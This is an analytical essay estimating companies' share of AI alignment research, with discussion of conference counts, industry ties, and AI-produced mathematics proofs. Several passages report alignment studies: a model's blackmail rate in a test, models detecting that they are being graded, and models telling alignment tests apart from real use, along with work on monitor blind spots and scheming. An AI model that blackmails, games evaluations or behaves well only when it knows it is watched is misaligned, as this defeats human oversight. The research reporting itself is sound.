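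Outsiders could measure the acceleration, but explaining it is harder. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that METR overlooked the simplest explanation. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, so two years of ordinary improvements may have arrived at once in a model released around March 2026. OpenAI's internal records could probably settle the question.

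Open-weight models help in a similar way. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for measures such as log-perplexity, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. One objection is that models can keep improving through later training even if their log-perplexity stays the same. Ivanov tested this on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure it does, a cap would slow progress by about half at most.

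This kind of analysis depends on what companies choose to release. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own curve, while noting that "labs rarely share this kind of data" (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The data describe how capable the models are, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the models do what people intend.

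Partnerships give outsiders more access, but with conditions. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the organisation evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But METR can't always publish the evidence. One of its graphs of AI progress identified some models only by number. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had to guess which models they were, and noted that METR wasn't allowed to share most of the relevant data.

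The need for access should raise the company share, through both papers that companies write alone and joint work like the o3 study. The forecast already allows for some of this, because it uses the higher anchor of 37% for subjects that often need large models or a company's systems. It would still be too low if well over 37% of the papers on those subjects have a company author.

### Alignment training improves the product

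Companies had little commercial reason to publish on fairness, which was one of the likelier explanations for their low share of that research. Alignment is different because a model that ignores instructions or cheats on its tests is a worse product. Anthropic says its alignment researchers develop methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, which is also a fair description of product development. Anthropic later used the methods that Kutasov and colleagues studied to train models it sells.

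The motive is weaker for problems that customers don't see. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that cared only about its published test results could have stopped after that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

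Companies do some alignment research for reasons other than improving a chatbot. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Persuading policymakers may also serve a company's interests.

Companies also seem to have widened their interests since the 2024 survey of three developers, which found no papers on controlling misaligned models. In May and June 2026, Anthropic's alignment blog listed a set of tests for blind spots in AI monitors and a framework for countering AI systems that scheme in subtle ways. Two posts don't establish an industry-wide trend, but they weaken the assumption that companies will leave such subjects to others.

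A company may have a strong reason to do research but not to publish it, because a better way to train a model is also useful to competitors. Pachocki's hesitation over the perplexity record illustrates this. Anthropic has nevertheless published its training recipe in some detail. It has also released the software it uses to automate some alignment research, so that others can use it to align their own models. Commercial value probably raises companies' share of the papers, but by less than it raises their share of the research.

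### Findings that never reach a conference

A count of conference papers would miss at least two of the three studies of developers' models. Google reported its result in what Cheng calls a "short snippet" of a long safety report, and Anthropic published its study on a blog. The paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI follows the usual academic form, so a conference may still accept it.

Researchers already treat this kind of material as part of the literature. To show that models think about their graders, Højmark and colleagues cite several Anthropic documents, including a *system card*, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. For example, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and, in about 5% of sampled episodes, found signs that the model was aware of being graded even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.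 Outsiders couldn't have made that measurement because Claude's parameters aren't public.

Nonprofits publish outside conferences too. In November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, included a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because something in an alignment test looks fake. If models behave better when they recognise an alignment test, the results will overstate how well they behave elsewhere. This finding is significant for the field, but a count of conference papers would miss it unless the researchers also submit it to a conference.

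If companies publish many of their findings on their own websites rather than at conferences, their share of conference papers will be lower than the comparison fields suggest and lower than their share of all alignment research. A low company share at conferences would therefore be weak evidence that universities do most of the research. Web publications by nonprofits and independent researchers offset part of this bias, since they add to the total but not to the companies' part.

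Conference counts also missed some work in the comparison fields, including IBM's fairness toolkit and many talks by company security researchers. Only the extra work they miss in alignment distorts the comparison, and nobody seems to have measured how much that is. Counting every blog post as a paper would also be wrong. A short passage in a safety report may contain an important result, but it rarely gives enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment.

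Some research is never published. Companies have good reasons to withhold results that would help competitors or attackers, and weaker reasons to withhold embarrassing ones. Outsiders can't count this research, so they can infer the likely direction of the bias it causes but not its size.

### Nonprofits don't fit a two-sector table

Alignment research has many specialist nonprofits, so a paper without a company author doesn't necessarily come from a university. A table divided only into academia and industry would list METR's analysis of the OpenAI record under academia, although METR is not a university. It would list the o3 study under industry and omit Apollo Research's part in it.

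Nonprofits, however, are less prominent at conferences than in lists of safety organisations. Companies employ about a quarter of the staff in the 2025 list of technical safety organisations, and nonprofits employ many of the others. But only 16% of the 2026 conference papers on safety had a link to any organisation or funder in the conference count, including companies.

Philanthropic funding also complicates the comparison. About 5% of the conference papers on safety name Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, while about 10% of papers at leading AI conferences in general name a company as a funder. A foundation doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a company to want flattering results. But a single large funder can still influence which problems researchers choose.

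Adding a third category for nonprofits would fix most of the counting problem, but it wouldn't show how independent those nonprofits are, because organisations such as METR and Apollo Research rely on developers for access to unreleased models. A nonprofit that depends on a company's goodwill may be more cautious than a university group that works only with open-weight models.

### Independence when a company controls the job or the data

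A dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of how freely company researchers can work with outsiders. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

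The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the job was to talk to METR and that the company objected to how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders haven't seen the messages or the full investigation, so they can't tell which account is more accurate. Even if the researchers are right, a single dispute at one company isn't enough to tell how often such things happen or whether they affect published research. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru was over a paper, while this one seems to have been over contact with an outside evaluator. If it made other employees more cautious, it would probably damage the partnerships that give outsiders access. Confidential surveys of safety staff at several developers,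 or records of how many papers each company blocks, would be much better evidence.

Social media research offers more evidence on what happens when companies control the data. Researchers depend on the platforms for data and for experiments on users, and have no equivalent of an open-weight model. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examines 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It counts an author as tied to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft if they had received funding from the company, worked there or written a paper with its employees in the previous three to five years, depending on the journal's disclosure rules.

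| Articles | Share |
|---|---|
| With an author employed by a company | 8% |
| With any tie that a reader could find in the article | 20% |
| With any tie found in public records | 49% |

Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The definition is broad enough to include having recently written an unrelated paper with a Microsoft employee. But public records also miss a lot. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public data had captured only 14% of the years in which the editors had company funding.

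Industry ties are concentrated among a few people. Only 21% of the authors had one, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Researchers with ties tend to be prominent. Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a tie, and 34% of the academic editors who handled the papers had one. The study estimates that about 80% of the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie. That figure is less certain because it assumes that the 82 reviewers whose names were public are typical of the rest.

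Articles with industry ties were scarce in research on how platforms work, but more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation. Social media companies have an author on only 8% of these papers, a much smaller share than companies have in AI generally, even though they control their data more tightly than AI developers control the means of studying language models. So control over data doesn't necessarily lead to a high company share. It may instead lead to many university papers by people with past or present ties to the company. The comparison is loose, because general science journals publish many social scientists and few engineers, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the access argument.

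### Which differences would change the forecast most?

No one has measured any of these effects on alignment papers, so the sizes below are illustrations based on invented assumptions. They start from the forecast of 27.8% for the 2,328 conference papers on safety and are listed from largest to smallest.

| Difference | Assumption | Effect on the company share |
|---|---|---|
| Publication outside conferences | Companies post one finding elsewhere for every two conference papers | Down 7 points at conferences, or up 5 to 9 points for all published research |
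| Commercial value | Companies have an author on 50% of the papers on the four most commercially useful subjects, up from 37% | Up 5 points |
| Access to models | One in ten papers on the high-anchor subjects needs a company author | Up 2.5 points |
| Nonprofits | Nonprofits without company coauthors write an additional 5% of papers | Down 1 point |
| Independence | Companies influence staff and partners but don't change who is listed as an author | None |

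The publication row has two results because the forecast's 27.8% could be companies' share of all published research or their share of conference papers. In the first case, if companies publish a third of their findings outside conferences, their share of conference papers falls to 20%. In the second, they have about 647 conference papers and another 324 findings elsewhere, which raises their share of everything published to 37%, or only to 33% if nonprofits and independent researchers also have 324 findings outside conferences.

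Commercial value comes next because the four subjects it affects (alignment training, safeguards, scalable oversight and monitoring) make up 873 of the 2,328 papers. Access matters less under these assumptions because most questions don't require a developer's own training runs. The two effects also overlap, since research that improves a product often requires a company's systems. Even if they didn't overlap at all, they would raise the forecast only to about 35%, roughly the company share in AI as a whole.

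The order of the middle rows could easily change. If one in five papers on the high-anchor subjects needed a company author, access would matter as much as commercial value. Publication would stay at the top unless companies post far fewer findings outside conferences than is assumed in the table. Someone could check this by listing the alignment findings that the leading developers released in one year and recording which also appeared at a conference.

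## What changes when AI systems do much of the research?

The comparison fields are still a fair guide to whose names will appear on alignment papers, but may be a poor guide to who produces the findings once AI systems do much of the work. In autumn 2026, companies' models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, two subjects that need little equipment and in which academics had done most of the research. Alignment research may shift to companies' models more slowly, because a computer can check a proof but not a claim that a model is honest.

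### Cheap mathematics didn't stay in universities

Low costs may not be enough to keep research in universities, even in mathematics, where a researcher needs little more than a laptop. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, all produced by a model that it hadn't made public. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists some of the most important for computer scientists, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called the construction "alien craziness". Almost none of the 372 proofs appeared to have been understood by anyone yet.

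On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Two companies most likely solved such an old problem on the same day because both had a strong enough model.

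Most of the October results were cheap. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI got most of them by giving a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of computing on its most expensive ChatGPT plan. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert that very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result. They also note that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% of them. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result.

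Of the 372 results, 63% solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

Some results were far more expensive. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a problem about the equations of fluid flow (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026)). Few mathematics departments could pay for that much computation, which is up to 880,000 agent-hours. A department could easily have paid for the typical October result, but it couldn't get access to the model.

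This weakens the claim that cheap research stays in universities. Low costs protect a university's position only if it can use the same tools as everyone else. The explanation based on commercial value holds up better. Companies had little reason to prove theorems when they gained only the theorem, but a famous proof now advertises the model that found it. OpenAI also says it tests its internal models on mathematics as part of developing tools for scientists.

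Companies produced many of the most prominent results, but other people probably still wrote most mathematics papers. Even if we counted all 372 results as company papers and compared them only with the 1,665 papers submitted to one theory conference that autumn, they would make up 18% of the combined total.

### Two academic authors and a company's model

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) is the clearest case of authorship hiding the source of the work, although the two authors concealed nothing. The paper gives faster algorithms for two textbook problems. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The obvious method takes about n² steps, and many researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm refutes that assumption by taking about n^1.9992 steps, although for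 a million numbers this saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the paper lowers its exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

The title page lists two authors, Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT. They explain in the abstract and acknowledgements that Claude discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead produced the algorithm, in a session of 16 million output tokens (word fragments) with no human input. Anthropic shared it with the two academics in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

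They made a substantial contribution of their own by simplifying and strengthening the algorithm, connecting it to known results and deriving further consequences. They had tried similar approaches before, without success.

The table applies the counting rules to the paper as published, and then as if Claude were a third author employed by Anthropic.

| Rule | As published | With Claude as an Anthropic author |
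|---|---|---|
| Any-industry | Not a company paper | Company paper |
| Author-weighted | 0% company | 33% company |
| Industry-only | Not a company paper | Not a company paper |
| Lead organisation | A university, going by affiliations; Anthropic, going by the abstract | Probably Anthropic |

Weighting by citations would make the error worse, because the paper will probably attract many citations and the first three rules would credit all of them to universities. Searching the acknowledgements for company names would find Anthropic's role but would not distinguish it from a small grant to the authors. The university affiliations are also debatable, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams state that they did the work as individuals and not as part of their university duties.

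Anthropic had instead named the model as the author of an earlier paper, Claude (2026), which is about the Riemann zeta function and dated 11 August. Two of the company's mathematicians "take responsibility for its communication". A count of authors by human affiliation would have no one to classify for this paper.

The claimed Riemann proof raises the more familiar problem of how to count an author with two affiliations. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) links Alpöge to both Anthropic and Harvard University. Under the author-weighted rule, a paper he wrote alone would count as 100% company work if it listed only Anthropic, and 50% if it listed both.

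Conferences are unlikely to fix this by listing models as authors. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires every author to be human for its 2027 edition. FAccT, the main fairness conference, also bars AI systems from authorship. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it. Authors must also disclose using AI to generate ideas.

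Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. If authors also named the model and said whether it was public, researchers could count papers that depended on a developer's private model separately from those that used public models.

### Twice as many submissions

Public models have the opposite effect on authorship, because they let people outside the leading companies write more. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had expected, even though they limited each author to five papers.

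Submissions rose at other conferences too. In explaining STOC's new rules, its organisers report increases of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. At ICLR, submissions went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years. ICLR is one of the three conferences in the main count of alignment papers, so alignment research will probably see a similar increase.

The organisers blame AI tools, which make it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. They now require every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

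The STOC list gives names without affiliations, so it doesn't show which sector the extra papers came from. Universities seem the most likely source, since they have most of the theorists and academics need papers to get jobs. The submissions are public and give affiliations, so someone could check.

If outsiders account for the growth, the company share of papers falls even when companies publish as much as before. Take the 27.8% forecast for alignment research. If the papers without a company author grew as much as STOC's submissions did, by a factor of 2.08, the company share would be

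27.8 ÷ (27.8 + 72.2 × 2.08) = 15.6%

With ICLR's threefold growth, it would be 11.4%. These figures depend on conferences accepting the extra papers at the usual rate. A conference that stayed the same size and chose papers well might keep much the same mix of authors.

Academics could write a larger share of papers without producing a larger share of findings. Many of the extra papers will be minor, and STOC's organisers already expect many more mediocre ones. Developers also get to use each model before the public does. By the time the public can use a model as good as the one behind the October release, the 372 problems that OpenAI's model could make progress on will no longer be open in the same form.

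Even when outsiders solve something important, a company's model may have supplied the idea. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked and simplified the proof. If they all work at universities, every counting rule would classify the paper as purely academic.

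It may be right to count the spanning-tree paper as academic work, since Khanna and colleagues chose the problem and took responsibility for the answer. Biology papers don't list a microscope's manufacturer as an author, although a microscope doesn't come up with the main idea, as the AI system did here. For measuring who controls a field's direction, whether outsiders can choose their own problems seems more important than who built the tool. By that standard, the spanning-tree paper is academic work and the 3SUM paper mostly isn't.

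### Does alignment research resemble mathematics?

What works in formal mathematics probably won't work for most of the field, because the field's results are much harder to check. A model can use Lean to check quickly whether a proof is right, with almost no room for argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof within a day, after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran similar checks at MIT with the help of Claude Code, a public tool. One of the programs checked the full proof in under half an hour.

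Nothing comparable exists for a claim that a model is honest or that a training method will keep working. Rando and colleagues pointed out that researchers don't have a formal definition of a harmful answer. Agent foundations, the subject closest to pure mathematics, accounts for 27 of the 2,328 alignment papers in the conference count, or about 1%. Adding robustness and red-teaming, where a successful attack is often fairly easy to recognise, brings the total to 26%.

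Automatic checking makes a difference even within mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that by 20 November no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. Most alignment findings can't be certified this way, so experts would have to check the ones that AI systems produce, and universities have many experts.

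The main reason for caution is that outsiders mostly can't test developers' internal models. In mathematics, the leading results came from such models, and progress was very fast. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August. It announced the fluid-flow result from that model 11 days later. A developer could have an internal model that is good at alignment research well before outsiders find out.

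### What if developers keep their best models?

So far, outsiders have waited months rather than years for access to new models. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes Astra's results from early August, when only OpenAI could use the model. By late November, Khanna and colleagues were using a later version to solve a major problem of their own. OpenAI says it is also working to release the model behind the October results.

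If companies withheld their models from outside researchers, that would probably matter more than any difference between alignment and the comparison fields. Universities write most AI papers partly because they have many students, but a company with thousands of capable agents would no longer be short of labour. The other likely causes would remain. Academics would still need publications and be freer to criticise companies, and a company would still gain little from a study that embarrassed it. Fairness and privacy research may therefore stay academic for longer than alignment research.

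The table gives four hypothetical cases, all starting from the 27.8% forecast. "Source" means the share of papers whose main work came from a company's staff or its private models.

| Case | Company share by authorship | Company share by source |
|---|---|---|
| Public models double outsiders' papers and leave company papers unchanged | 16% | 16% |
| Public models double everyone's papers | 28% | 28% |
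| Outsiders' papers double, and private models quadruple company papers | 44% | 44% |
| The same, but companies give half of their results to academics to write up | 22% | 44% |

In the last case, counting affiliations would give companies a smaller share than the forecast predicts, although counting by where the results came from would give them a much larger one. The 3SUM paper is a real example of this arrangement, but there is no sign yet that it is common. The company would also choose which academics to approach, which results to share and when the academics could talk about them.

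Academics would still have plenty of work, but more of it might be checking and explaining companies' results. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to work out the ideas in Alpöge's proof for themselves. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences for understanding major AI results, so companies may also pay for some of this work.

If developers release their best models promptly, university groups could use them to run many more experiments on open-weight models, and companies' share of alignment papers could fall well below 28%. The university groups would still lack the developers' training records.
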